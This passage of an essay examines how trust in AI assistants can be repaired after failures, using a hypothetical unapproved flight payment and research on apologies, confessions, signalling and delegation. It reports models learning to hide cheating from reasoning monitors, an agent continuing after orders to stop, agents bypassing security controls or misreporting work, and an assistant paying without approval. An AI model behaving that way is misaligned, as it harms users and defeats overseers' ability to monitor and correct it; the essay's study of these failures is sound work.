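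Training can make matters worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model kept cheating but learned to hide its intention, and the researchers recommend against strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports a similar case, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well during one training run. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought its behaviour had improved a great deal. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example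 of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

In the second version of the Lisbon story, the best evidence of what went wrong is in the assistant's working notes, which mention the rule to ask first and then the expiring fare. If training had taught the model to leave such remarks out, the same payment would look like an innocent lapse. A provider could cause this unintentionally by rewarding the explanations that users rated most highly. That would probably lead to fewer admissions, since people respond better to an error than to a choice that put something else ahead of them.

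### Training a model to confess

Researchers at OpenAI have instead tried rewarding a model for admitting its failures. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 answer a request as usual, then write a separate report on its answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A second model grades the report only for honesty. Nothing in the report can lower the reward for the original answer, so the model gains nothing in training by hiding a failure.

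The researchers tested this on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as cheating on a test or ignoring an instruction. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. That figure includes cases in which the model did nothing wrong, so it failed to confess to a higher share of its actual misbehaviour. The researchers thought that when the model didn't confess, it had often failed to recognise the problem, and they saw less sign of deliberate concealment.

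This is more encouraging than the research on hints, partly because the task is easier. To report that it paid without asking, a model only has to compare its instructions with its actions, both of which may be in the text it is reading. Explaining why it paid would require the model to identify which part of that text had influenced it.

A confession is also limited to what the model can see. In the Lisbon flight example, a confession would probably work well in the second version, where the rule and the payment are both in the text. In the third, the model would list the instructions that remained after compaction and honestly report that it had followed them all. In the first, it might report that it had booked the date the user asked for, because it would still be reading "5/6" as 6 May.

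Joglekar and colleagues present confessions as a way to detect bad behaviour, not to prevent it. For trust repair, their most useful idea may be to keep the confession separate from the reply to the user. When an assistant apologises, it has to deal with an annoyed customer, and its provider will be tempted to train its apologies for that purpose. A confession graded only for honesty could go into the record of the breach unchanged.

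### What the assistant can say about the flight

An assistant's explanation usually mixes facts that a log can show with claims that nobody has established. Software writes a log automatically as events happen, so the log doesn't depend on the model's later explanation. The table separates the facts from the claims in the three versions of the Lisbon story.

| Version | What a log can show | What the assistant can only infer | What only the provider can establish |
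|---|---|---|---|
| Misread date | The user approved "5/6", and the assistant paid for 6 May | It put the month before the day | How often the model misreads dates written this way |
| Rule read but broken | The rule was in the model's text, and its notes mention the fare expiring | The expiring fare led it to pay | Whether it would have asked first if the fare had not been expiring |
| Rule dropped | The rule appears in January's messages but not in the summary | It would have asked first if it had still had the rule | Whether restoring the rule changes what it does, and how often summaries lose rules |

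The third column needs words such as "probably", because a log shows the order of events but not what caused them. A missing rule may not fully explain the payment, since the model might have paid even with the rule in place, just as OpenClaw carried on after two orders to stop.

The provider can find out much as Turpin and colleagues did, by changing one thing and watching the result. It could rerun the booking in a simulation, 100 times with the original summary and 100 times with the missing rule put back. If the assistant paid without asking 95 times in the first set and 3 times in the second, the missing rule would explain most of the failure. If it paid without asking 95 times and 80 times, the model would have a problem that a better summary could not fix. Neither the assistant nor the user can run this experiment during a chat.

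The product should show the user the actual log entries. If the model only describes them, it could make up an entry, just as it could make up a purchase or an explanation for its failure. With the entries on the screen, the assistant could say: "The log shows the payment and no approval from you. Your rule wasn't in the summary I was working from. That is probably why I didn't ask, but I can't confirm it." If it can't access a log, it should say so and not claim to know the cause.

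Users may find such an answer less satisfying than a confident story. Ferrin and colleagues found that declining to comment repaired little trust, but the accused people in their experiments would not say whether they were guilty. Here the assistant admits the payment and is uncertain only about the reason. None of the experiments on apologies described so far tested that combination, so its effect on trust is unknown. The user would at least know what she still has to find out.

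The provider's explanation needs evidence as well. Meta has an interest in claiming that Muse was merely confused, because that would make the fault a bad answer rather than a privacy violation. Stone and Singleton described what the software permits, not what it did on Aten's Mac. Establishing what it did would take a record of the data that reached Muse just before it sent the notification. 凤凰网 mentions a common view that Meta should have worked with Aten to find the cause instead of denying that anything had happened.

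The same report describes a complaint that Meta did investigate. Matt Robb, who makes YouTube videos, was selling things on Facebook Marketplace when Muse gave away his home address, and a buyer turned up while he was out. Robb himself said that a permission he had given Muse led to the problem. He therefore has something specific to change, while neither Muse nor Meta gave Aten that.

Until someone has established why the assistant failed, it shouldn't save its own guess as a fact. An invented explanation in a chat may mislead the user once, but if the assistant stores that explanation, it can retrieve it months later and present it as something it remembers.

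## What happens when the failure recurs after an apology?

Suppose the user with the Lisbon flight accepts the assistant's apology and leaves payments switched on. In June the assistant buys her an 85-euro train ticket without asking, then apologises in much the same words. This second breach also gives her reason to doubt the first apology. Most of the experiments described so far ended after one failure and one reply, so they can't show how people respond to this.

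### Three failures by the same robot

In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 240 people worked on a task with a robot that failed three times. Depending on the participant's group, the robot apologised, denied the failure, explained it or promised to do better. No reply fully restored participants' ratings of the robot's overall trustworthiness, its ability or its integrity. Denials did worst throughout. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and all three restored ratings of its benevolence.

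People could still think the robot meant well after they had stopped thinking it was good at the job. A user in that position might keep an assistant out of goodwill, although its record gives her less and less reason to rely on it.

In Wadley's article *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*, Esterwood says a robot should be sure it has mastered a task before it tries to win back trust. An assistant can admit a failure straight away, but by this reasoning it should wait until something has changed before it says the failure won't happen again. This advice is more useful than Robert's comment in the same article that the experiment's results support the adage "three strikes and you're out". The experiment stopped at three failures, so it doesn't show that the third is a turning point.

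*When Robots Say No* points out that the failures may have come too close together for trust to recover in between. In its own experiment, 38 people played a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot that, halfway through, didn't come when they called. It told half of them "I'm busy", and told the others that it had to help someone leave the building first. Trust dropped from about 8 out of 10 to 4.26 without the explanation and 4.74 with it. By the end of the game, after no further refusals, it had risen to 6.21 and 7.89.

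The explanation therefore made little difference at first but a good deal later. A second failure soon after the first would probably interrupt that recovery. It would also justify less trust, since it suggests that nobody has fixed the fault.

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, 54 people solved six puzzles with a robot that failed in three of them. The robot froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or carried on as if it were holding a piece it had failed to pick up. Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw each kind once. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure and changed much less after that.

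Whether the failures were the same or different had no significant effect on trust. People thought the robot less intelligent after a second failure of a new kind than after a repeat of the first, perhaps because a repeated fault seems confined to one part of the machine. That difference had disappeared by the third failure. However, the robot never promised to stop failing. If it had, a repeated failure might well have looked worse than a new one.

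The robot's response had a clearer effect. After some failures it said nothing. After others it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised for any trouble and asked the participant to make any fixes needed. In a third version it named the fault, apologised and made any fixes itself. When the robot had misplaced or failed to pick up a piece, people trusted it more after either acknowledgement than after silence, and trust was not significantly lower after the vague acknowledgement than after the precise one. This is mildly encouraging for an assistant that can admit it made an unapproved payment but can't establish why.

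Silence also left people unsure what to do next, and one participant was "very lost and unsure whether to help or not". When the robot only froze, acknowledging the failure did not help.

The same paper cites a 2024 experiment in which robots that corrected their own repeated errors without asking permission restored more trust than robots that waited for approval. Applying that finding to the Lisbon flight is risky because the assistant's mistake was acting without approval, and it would repeat that mistake if it cancelled the booking on its own initiative.

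### When the assistant breaks its promise

*Oops, I Did It Again* also describes two experiments on promises with opposite results. In one (Karli, Cao and Huang, 2023), a robot's promise to perform better raised trust more than an explanation of the failure did. In the other (Nesset et al., 2023), the robot made a promise and then failed again, and trust fell further than it did when the robot had not responded to its failure at all.

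The two results are compatible because a promise raises expectations at once, but whether that helps in the end depends on whether the failure recurs. Schweitzer and colleagues found a similar pattern in their money game, where false assurances slowed the recovery of trust long after the partner had begun to behave well.

An assistant's model can write a promise without any information about whether the product can keep it. OpenClaw's agent promised not to break its user's rule again, although nothing forced it to follow the note it had just saved. In the third version of the Lisbon story, "I'll always ask from now on" would be an even worse promise, because the same software could drop the rule from the next summary. "I've saved the rule, but I can't guarantee that I'll follow it" would raise trust less, but it would also give the assistant less of a promise to break in June.

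### What Uber's late riders did

*Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on 1.5 million Uber riders who had arrived late, which gives a better idea of what repeated apologies do outside the laboratory. One of the researchers, John List, was Uber's chief economist at the time. A trip counted as late if its delay was among roughly the worst 5 per cent in its city, usually 10 to 15 minutes over the estimate. Riders on very late trips later spent 5 to 10 per cent less with Uber than similar riders who arrived on time.

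An hour after the late trip, Uber emailed most of the riders. The researchers compared four approaches: no apology, a basic apology, an apology admitting that the estimate was off, and a commitment ("We're working hard to give you arrival times that you can count on"). They tested each with and without a five-dollar coupon, which made eight groups, including one that received neither an apology nor a coupon. They then followed everyone's spending for 84 days.

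In the first week, riders who received the basic apology and a coupon spent about 1.5 per cent more than riders who received nothing, even after subtracting the coupon's value. Apologies without a coupon had no significant effect on spending once the researchers allowed for differences between riders. The commitment looked worst over time. Riders who received it without a coupon took about 1 per cent fewer trips over the 84 days than riders who heard nothing, although the evidence for this difference is not strong.

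Halperin and colleagues conclude that "money speaks louder than words". Their results arguably support the stronger claim that the apology itself added almost nothing, because a coupon with no apology also raised first-week spending by 1.5 per cent. But a coupon sent after a late ride had a larger effect than the same coupon sent at a random time, so riders may have understood it as an apology.

Some riders later had a second and third late trip, and the researchers randomly chose which of them would receive another apology. In the short term, the first apology with a coupon raised spending by about 2 per cent. A second apology with a coupon made no significant difference compared with sending no new message, and a third significantly reduced spending. Repeated apologies without a coupon had no significant effect.

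According to the researchers, an apology implies a promise to do better, so customers who receive one hold the company to a higher standard and react more strongly to the next failure. This doesn't fully explain the effect of the third apology. The riders who received it and the comparison group had all had three late trips and two earlier apologies, so Uber had already let both groups down in the same way. Perhaps the third email reminded riders of a pattern they might otherwise have overlooked.

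Spending is also an imperfect measure of trust, because a rider who no longer believes Uber's estimates can keep using the service and leave 20 minutes earlier.

### Why a free apology tells the user little

Benjamin Ho, another of the Uber researchers, had already modelled apologies as signals in a 2012 paper, which Halperin and colleagues used to design the experiment. In the model, a customer sees a bad result but can't tell whether the company is untrustworthy or just had bad luck. An apology is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy companies are more likely to offer it. If apologising is free and helps to keep customers, both kinds of company will do it, so an apology won't help the customer tell them apart.

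A cost can distinguish a trustworthy company from an untrustworthy one if regaining trust is worth more to the trustworthy company. It usually is, because customers eventually find out about an untrustworthy company and leave.

The same reasoning applies to any agent that wants to be trusted again, whether that is an assistant or its provider. Call the value of renewed trust V_R for an agent that will behave and V_U for one that will not, and let c be the cost of a convincing apology. An agent gains by apologising only if renewed trust is worth more to it than the apology costs. The agent that will behave is therefore willing to apologise as long as c is no higher than V_R, and the other is deterred once c is higher than V_U. The apology separates them when

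V_U < c ≤ V_R

Suppose V_R is 100 and V_U is 20.

| Cost of the apology | Net gain if the agent will behave | Net gain if it will not | Who apologises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | Both |
| 50 | 50 | −30 | Only the agent that will behave |
| 120 | −20 | −100 | Neither |

Only in the middle row does an apology give the user a reason to trust the agent.

The value of 20 depends on how soon the user would catch another failure. If each payment she leaves unchecked is worth 10 to the provider, and an assistant she trusts will handle ten of them, her trust is worth 100 to a provider that has fixed the fault. If the provider hasn't fixed it and she discovers this after two payments, her trust is worth 20. But if she doesn't look at her statement until all ten have gone through, her trust is worth 100 in both cases. No apology, whatever its cost, can then show her whether the fault has been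 fixed, so a costly apology is informative only if someone is still checking the payments.

Ho's model also predicts that apologies will lose their effect as evidence accumulates. Suppose the user starts 90 per cent sure her assistant is reliable, and an unreliable one is five times as likely to pay without asking. By Bayes' rule, one unapproved payment reduces her confidence to 64 per cent, a second to 26 and a third to 7. Suppose also that a reliable assistant is twice as likely as an unreliable one to offer a particular apology, such as one with a refund. After one failure, it would raise her confidence from 64 to 78 per cent. If it came only after the third failure, it would raise her confidence from 7 to 13 per cent, and she would still be right to switch payments off.

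The Uber data gave the model some support, since apologies were least effective after moderately late rides. Ho reasons that even a good company can have slight delays and that extreme delays suggest bad weather or traffic, so a moderate delay points most clearly to a problem with the company. The customer is then less unsure about the company, so an apology is less likely to change their mind. The model also predicts that apologies work best on new customers, but the results for that prediction were mixed and imprecise.

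### What could an assistant give up?

Generating an apology costs a provider almost nothing, so it belongs in the first row of the table. An assistant has no money of its own, so the provider has to pay any real cost. When it does, the user may learn something about the provider's confidence in its product, but not necessarily anything about the model.

The most obvious cost is compensation. A refund of 640 euros repairs the damage from the Lisbon flight, but a single refund costs the same whether or not the provider has fixed the fault. A standing commitment to refund every unapproved payment would be more informative. If one payment in 1,000 were unapproved, at 640 euros each, the commitment would cost an average of 64 cents per payment. If one in 50 were unapproved, it would cost 12.80 euros. A provider that knew its assistant was unreliable would therefore have a strong reason not to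 offer this. A rich company might still offer it and treat the cost as marketing, so the commitment is evidence that the assistant is reliable but doesn't prove it.

The assistant could also give up a permission, such as access to the user's card. This is a weak signal if the user could have switched off access herself, but it prevents another unapproved payment whether or not the apology meant anything. The software that controls payments has to remove the access, because a model that only writes "I no longer have access to your card" still has it.

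A provider can also back its apology by putting a permission at risk. In one version of Ho's model, a company that apologises accepts that the customer will leave at once if it fails again. A provider could similarly design its product to switch off payment access automatically after the next unapproved payment. Suppose that losing this access would cost the provider 60, and that the chance of another unapproved payment is 5 per cent if the fault is fixed and 75 per cent if it isn't. The expected cost is then 3 for the first provider, which has fixed the fault, and 45 for the second, which hasn't. With the values above, the first still gains 97 by accepting the condition, while the second loses 25.

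A promise that takes no effort to make can still be informative, but only if the provider loses something when the assistant breaks it and the user can tell that it was broken. A chatbot's promise normally meets neither condition.

As a third possibility, the provider could let an independent tester run hundreds of simulated bookings and publish how often the assistant paid without asking. The provider would have to pay the tester and, more importantly, risk a bad result, and that risk is greater if its fix didn't work. A published test also gives the user direct evidence of the assistant's reliability, whereas with a refund she has to infer it from what the provider was willing to pay. Outside checks therefore seem the best of the three as a basis for warranted trust, provided that the tester uses the same model, memory and permissions as the user does.

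### Do language models act on their apologies?

The signalling model assumes that an agent decides whether to apologise based on what it will do next. Language models may not work that way. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested Mistral Large 3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect.

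The players tried to avoid penalty points. In the standard version, each received 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received none and the other received 10. Each player always did better by defecting, whatever the other did, but both did better if they both cooperated than if they both defected. Two other versions changed the penalties but kept this conflict.

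The researchers told two copies of the same model how the last round had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and chose a reason from a list. Each then saw the other's decision and message and made its next move. Of the 8,640 recorded exchanges, 480 gave the models only the result of the last round, 7,680 also gave them the result and apologies from the round before, and 480 tested apologies with compensation.

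After both players had defected, Mistral cooperated less often when it apologised (about 49 per cent of trials) than when it didn't (94 per cent). Claude showed the opposite pattern, cooperating in 79 per cent of trials with an apology and 51 per cent without one. GPT-5.5 and Gemini cooperated almost every time after apologising, but they apologised so consistently that there were very few trials without an apology for comparison. Their apologies accurately predicted what they would do, but added little to what someone who knew the models would already expect.

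The models' stated reasons for apologising were also a poor guide to whether cooperation would follow. All four models could give "repair trust" as their reason for apologising after defecting against a partner that had cooperated. When the models had information about an earlier round, both players then cooperated in about 74 per cent of Claude's trials but only 23 per cent of Mistral's.

Reliable apologies did not always persuade the other player. After defecting against a partner that had cooperated, Gemini apologised and then cooperated in the next round 99 per cent of the time, but its partner cooperated only 46 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 96 and 66 per cent.

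In the compensation experiment, a model that apologised could take on some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers trials in which one player defected and the other cooperated. The last two columns include only apologies that came with compensation.

| Model | Apologies with compensation | Average payment | Apologising player then cooperated | Both then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
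| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 points | 36% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 points | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 points | 60% | 3% |

Compensation was not reliably associated with better behaviour. For Claude, both players cooperated less often after an apology with compensation (21 per cent) than after one without it (56 per cent).

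The size of the payments may be part of the reason. In the standard game, a player that intends to defect gets no penalty points if its partner trusts it and 6 if its partner defects too, so being trusted is worth 6 points. In the other two versions, it is worth 8. The average payments were all smaller than these gains, so under the signalling model they were too small to deter a player that meant to defect again.

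The models may have been less strategic than that suggests. Claude sometimes proposed that both players cooperate by choosing "OptionA", which was actually the defecting move. In one trial it recommended this and gave up 2 points, and then both players defected. Ufeoshi and colleagues say such mismatches could come from confusion, inconsistency or strategy, and they can't tell which from their experiment.

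Information about earlier apologies affected Claude most. After defecting against a cooperating partner, it apologised about 70 per cent of the time if both players had apologised in the round before, but 23 per cent if only Claude had. An assistant's apologies are normally one-sided, because the user has nothing to apologise for. If the same pattern holds for assistants, which nobody has tested, one that remembers its past apologies might become less likely to admit a new failure.

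These percentages may not hold for assistants. The models read a description of the earlier rounds instead of playing them. Each model faced only a copy of itself, not a human, and the experiment ended after one more move. The models also chose when to apologise, so the figures don't show that apologising changed what they did next. Mistral may have apologised more often when it was going to defect anyway.

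The comparison would still be useful to a provider. It could count how often its assistant pays without asking in the month after apologising for doing so, and compare that with the rate for similar users before any complaint. If the two rates are the same, users can't treat the apology as evidence that the assistant will ask before the next payment, however many of them accepted it.

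## How much trust should the user give back?

If an assistant loses nothing by apologizing, the user can learn little from the apology about what it will do next, so she has good reason to trust it only if she has other evidence. How trustworthy the assistant has to be depends on the task, because she can fix a bad restaurant booking with a phone call, but a bad flight booking can cost her hundreds of euros.

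Let p be the chance that the assistant gets a task wrong, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of checking its work. If she never checks, she loses pL per task on average. If she always checks, and catches every failure in time, she pays c per task. Relying on the assistant without checking is therefore cheaper when

pL < c, or p < c / L

Suppose checking a booking takes a user one minute, which she values at $1. For a $20 taxi, she can skip the check if the assistant fails less than 5 per cent of the time. For a $500 flight, it has to fail less than 0.2 per cent of the time, or once in 500 bookings. If the assistant fails once in 100 tasks, its flight bookings are worth checking but its taxi bookings are not.

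*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a fuller version of this choice, in which a worker can also do the task herself and can check more or less thoroughly. In their model, a tiny difference in how well two workers spot errors can mean that one should check the AI's work and the other shouldn't check it at all.

The worker who stops checking is the one who is bad at spotting errors. A check that catches only half of all failures prevents half as much loss, so skipping it for the taxi is better at any failure rate below 10 per cent. This makes the check less worthwhile without making the assistant more trustworthy, so the user might do better to book the taxi herself.

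Huang and colleagues also separate the worker's losses from her employer's. If the employer pays for the flight, a wasted $500 may mean only an awkward conversation for her, so she could sensibly stop checking long before her employer would want her to. A user who cares about the people her assistant writes to or spends money for should include their losses in L.

### How many clean tasks are enough?

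The user can't observe p directly, but she can count how often the assistant gets things right. Suppose the repair has removed whatever caused the earlier failure, so she can start counting from zero. An assistant that failed 5 per cent of the time would have a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, chance of completing 60 tasks without a failure. After 60 successes in a row, she can therefore rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence.

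For other numbers of tasks, she can solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives roughly

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the taxi and the flight, assuming the assistant makes two such payments a week.

| Possible loss | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean tasks needed | Time needed | Cost of checking them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5% | 60 | 7 months | $60 |
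| $500 | 0.2% | 1,500 | 14 years | $1,500 |

The last column matters because she has to check each task to know that it was clean. If she takes a lot of taxis, it's reasonable to spend $60 so that she can stop checking them. It isn't reasonable to spend $1,500 over 14 years to save a dollar per flight afterwards, so she should keep checking flights. If she finds one failure along the way, she doesn't have to start again, but the totals rise to about 95 tasks for taxis and 2,400 for flights.

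A 95 per cent standard is also stricter than the formula pL < c requires, since that formula depends only on the average chance of failure. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats every possible failure rate as equally likely, the chance that the next task fails after n clean ones is 1/(n + 2). That chance falls to 5 per cent after 18 clean tasks and 0.2 per cent after 498. These lower task counts would suit someone who cares only about her average costs and finds that starting assumption reasonable, though 498 flights would still take almost five years.

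All these figures assume that the tasks are similar, the results are independent, and the assistant doesn't change. Similarity is harder to achieve than it sounds. If the assistant ignored the payment rule because a fare was about to expire, only payments with a deadline test whether it would do so again. If only 3 of the 60 clean payments had a deadline, the failure rate under time pressure could still be as high as 63 per cent, at the same level of confidence.

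Independence can fail in a similar way. Sixty payments in one short conversation, with the rule in full view, don't test whether the assistant would retain the rule after context compaction. To check for that fault, the user would have to count conversations that the software had summarised.

A task in which something went wrong isn't clean, even if the user didn't notice. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that when an agent acts for someone, that person has to judge both whether the result is correct and whether the agent should have acted at all. If the assistant bought a flight without asking, that counts as a failure even if it was the right flight at a good price.

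Serious failures may also be harder to notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) compiled 23 kinds of failure from Reddit posts and asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to rate them. The users generally expected the more severe kinds to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). The severe failures they expected to miss included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and reporting work that the agent hadn't done. The ratings measure what users expected, not whether they noticed failures in practice, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. The posts do contain real cases, though. In one, an agent reported that it had updated 15 files, and its user later found that it had missed one.

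If the user would notice only half of the assistant's failures, she needs twice as many apparently clean tasks, or 120 for taxis and 3,000 for flights. Checking against her bank statement would avoid much of this problem, because the assistant doesn't write the statement. One of the 73 users now does something similar with code, reading the changes themselves "rather than trusting the agent's summary".

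### What counts as evidence of a repair?

Everything so far has assumed that the repair worked. The user doesn't know that, and the assistant's apology won't tell her if it would have apologised anyway. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

P(repaired | apology) = P(apology | repaired) × P(repaired) / P(apology)

If repaired and unrepaired assistants are equally likely to apologise, then P(apology | repaired) equals P(apology). The two terms cancel in Bayes' rule, so the apology doesn't change the user's confidence in the repair. Better wording doesn't help if the same model would produce it whether or not it had been repaired. An apology that requires a sacrifice can be informative because repaired and unrepaired assistants are then not equally likely to offer it.

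We can compare other kinds of evidence in the same way. Suppose an unrepaired assistant pays without asking in 5 per cent of ordinary payments, but in 80 per cent of cases that reproduce the conditions of the original failure. Suppose also that a repaired assistant never pays without asking, and that the user starts out 50 per cent sure that the assistant has been repaired.

| What the user observes | Chance if repaired | Chance if not repaired | Her confidence afterwards |
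|---|---|---|---|
| An apology | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| One ordinary payment, with approval | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| The failed case, passed once | 100% | 20% | 83% |
| The failed case, passed three times | 100% | 0.8% | 99% |

On these numbers, one pass on the failed case is worth about as much as 31 ordinary clean payments. The user can often arrange such a test herself. After the misread date, she could ask for a train on "7/8" and see which day the assistant proposes. After the broken rule, she could ask the assistant to book a refundable room at a price that expires soon. A dropped rule is harder to test, because she'd have to give the instruction early in a conversation long enough that the software summarises it.

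Three passes are limited evidence, because the 99 per cent depends on the tests being independent. A provider may have patched only the exact case that a customer complained about. Changing the city, the amount and the wording each time gives some protection against that.

A fix that someone can inspect may be stronger evidence still. If the software had dropped the rule from a summary, the product could now store payment rules separately and show the user that hers is in the text the model receives before each purchase. An unrepaired product couldn't show her that unless the display was false. The display would be very good evidence that the memory fault is gone, but it wouldn't tell her whether the model follows the rule.

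Narrowing a permission reduces the possible loss, so it can help without changing her opinion of the assistant. If software blocks any payment above $20 until she approves it, an unapproved payment can cost her at most $20, and the number of clean tasks she needs falls from 1,500 to 60. The limit should apply to a day's total spending, since an assistant stuck in a loop could make 25 payments of $20 in an afternoon. For expensive tasks, narrowing the permission is usually the only realistic option, because a user won't book enough flights in a lifetime to justify dropping the check.

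### Does the record survive an update?

Providers often replace the models inside their assistants. After an update, an assistant's past successes and failures should both count for less as evidence of how it will behave. The update may have removed the fault behind the Lisbon flight failure, but it may also have broken something that worked in all 60 payments since.

Researchers call it a negative flip when an update turns a right answer into a wrong one. This happens even in models that improve on average. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured negative flips in models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one standard prompt, the move from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 per cent of the older model's correct judgments. Going back would have lost 21.8 per cent of the newer model's, so the update was a clear improvement overall.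 The move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost only 2.3 per cent.

Payments may well be more stable than this, because asking before paying involves few borderline cases, while judging search results involves many. But even the smaller loss would be more than ten times the failure rate the user can accept for flights, and the larger one would be too high for taxis as well.

It would help if the user could tell which tasks an update had made riskier. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined signals available while a model is answering and found none that universally predicted whether an answer had flipped from right to wrong. The user may not even know that an update has happened. In a small manual trial reported in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on a database task one day and failed a test for safe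 encoding the next. The paper gives an unannounced infrastructure change as the suspected cause, although ordinary variation between a model's answers could also explain a single failure.

A spending limit enforced by separate software doesn't depend on which model is running, so it remains just as useful after a model update. For everything else, repeating the failed case after an update takes much less effort than starting the count again, but it tests only that fault.

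### How far should the doubt spread?

When an assistant mishandles a payment, the user should also trust it less with other tasks that the same cause could affect. If the assistant misread a date, she has reason to doubt its hotel bookings and calendar entries, but not its restaurant suggestions. If it read one of her rules and broke it, she has reason to doubt that it will keep the others, such as not mentioning her job search in emails.

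The effect can be large. Suppose careless models break a rule in 1 of 10 cases where it gets in the way of the task, and careful models do so in 1 of 1,000. The user starts out 10 per cent sure that her assistant is careless. After it breaks one rule in such a case, she should be 92 per cent sure, by Bayes' theorem. The chance that it will break her rule about emails the next time that rule gets in the way rises from 1.1 to 9.2 per cent, even though it has never broken that rule before.

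An integrity breach therefore justifies wider doubt than most competence breaches do. Participants in Mittal and colleagues' study seem to have agreed. After an agent bypassed a security control, one of the kinds of failure that discouraged them most, they rated their willingness to delegate again at about 2.1 out of 5.

People can also spread their doubts too widely. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a "one bad apple" effect, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. It also cites an experiment in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully extended their moral distrust to AI systems in general, more than they extended it to people in general when a person behaved the same way. The flight gives the user good reason to doubt other tasks that run on the same model or memory, but it is much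 weaker evidence against a different company's assistant.

Language models also differ in whom they distrust. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by what an agent would spend to avoid being wrong. Four agents had to assemble a four-part password to escape a room, and each could spend a coin to check a teammate's part. Any agent that offered a wrong password died, and if no agent offered a password, the game eliminated one at random. Chen compared how often each model paid for a check with how often it did so without memory of earlier games.

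Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent when a teammate was always right. After the teammate failed, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on that teammate, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 checked the whole team more. Some of that wider caution was reasonable, because the models never saw a wrong answer directly and had to infer who had given it.

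The models' response to timing is harder to justify. Two failures in a row made the two Claude models suspicious of the teammate for much longer than two failures far apart, even though the spaced failures included a more recent one. If failures are independent, only their number should matter, and if the teammate can improve, the recent one should matter more. Chen suggests that the models carry a compressed story about each teammate, and that two failures close together make a more convincing story. A user could likewise stay suspicious of an assistant for too long because its failures happened close together.

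Refusing to trust also hurt performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking almost six times per game, even with a teammate who had never been wrong. It did worst in every scenario with failures, and 99 per cent of its deaths came from the penalty for not deciding.

### Do people adjust their trust correctly?

Experiments have found that people can trust far too much or far too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict how well business students had done, or how many airline passengers had departed from each American state. Participants could base their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, which in most of the experiments were their own. The human forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's in the first task and 90 to 97 per cent more in the second.

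Participants who had watched the model at work were less likely to choose it, generally even when they had seen it beat the human. Watching the human make larger mistakes had no comparable effect. The participants apparently compared the model with a perfect forecaster, when they should have compared it with their actual alternative, the human. Before she takes over all her own bookings, the user with the Lisbon flight might ask how often she misreads dates herself. That comparison is less relevant if the assistant broke her rule by buying a flight without her approval, since she is unlikely to make that mistake herself.

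People can also trust a machine too much after seeing it fail. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues in which a robot guided volunteers to a conference room. With some of them, it entered the wrong room and turned in circles on the way. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway, and the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door they had come in by. In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had seen it perform badly minutes before.

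The researchers wondered whether participants knew they weren't in real danger or were just being polite, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*. Only a mistake during the emergency itself persuaded people not to follow the robot, and some followed it even then. Few users will ever rely on an assistant in a fire, but a user rushing to book a fare before it expires also has little time to remember the assistant's earlier failure.

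Explanations can raise trust without making it more accurate. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain with an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable versions unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation increased their trust and reliance, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

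A user who gets a good explanation of why the rule vanished from the summary may feel reassured because the failure now makes sense, but the same failure can happen again just as easily. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites more recent evidence that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without evaluating its content. In the same research, when the AI was wrong, people performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

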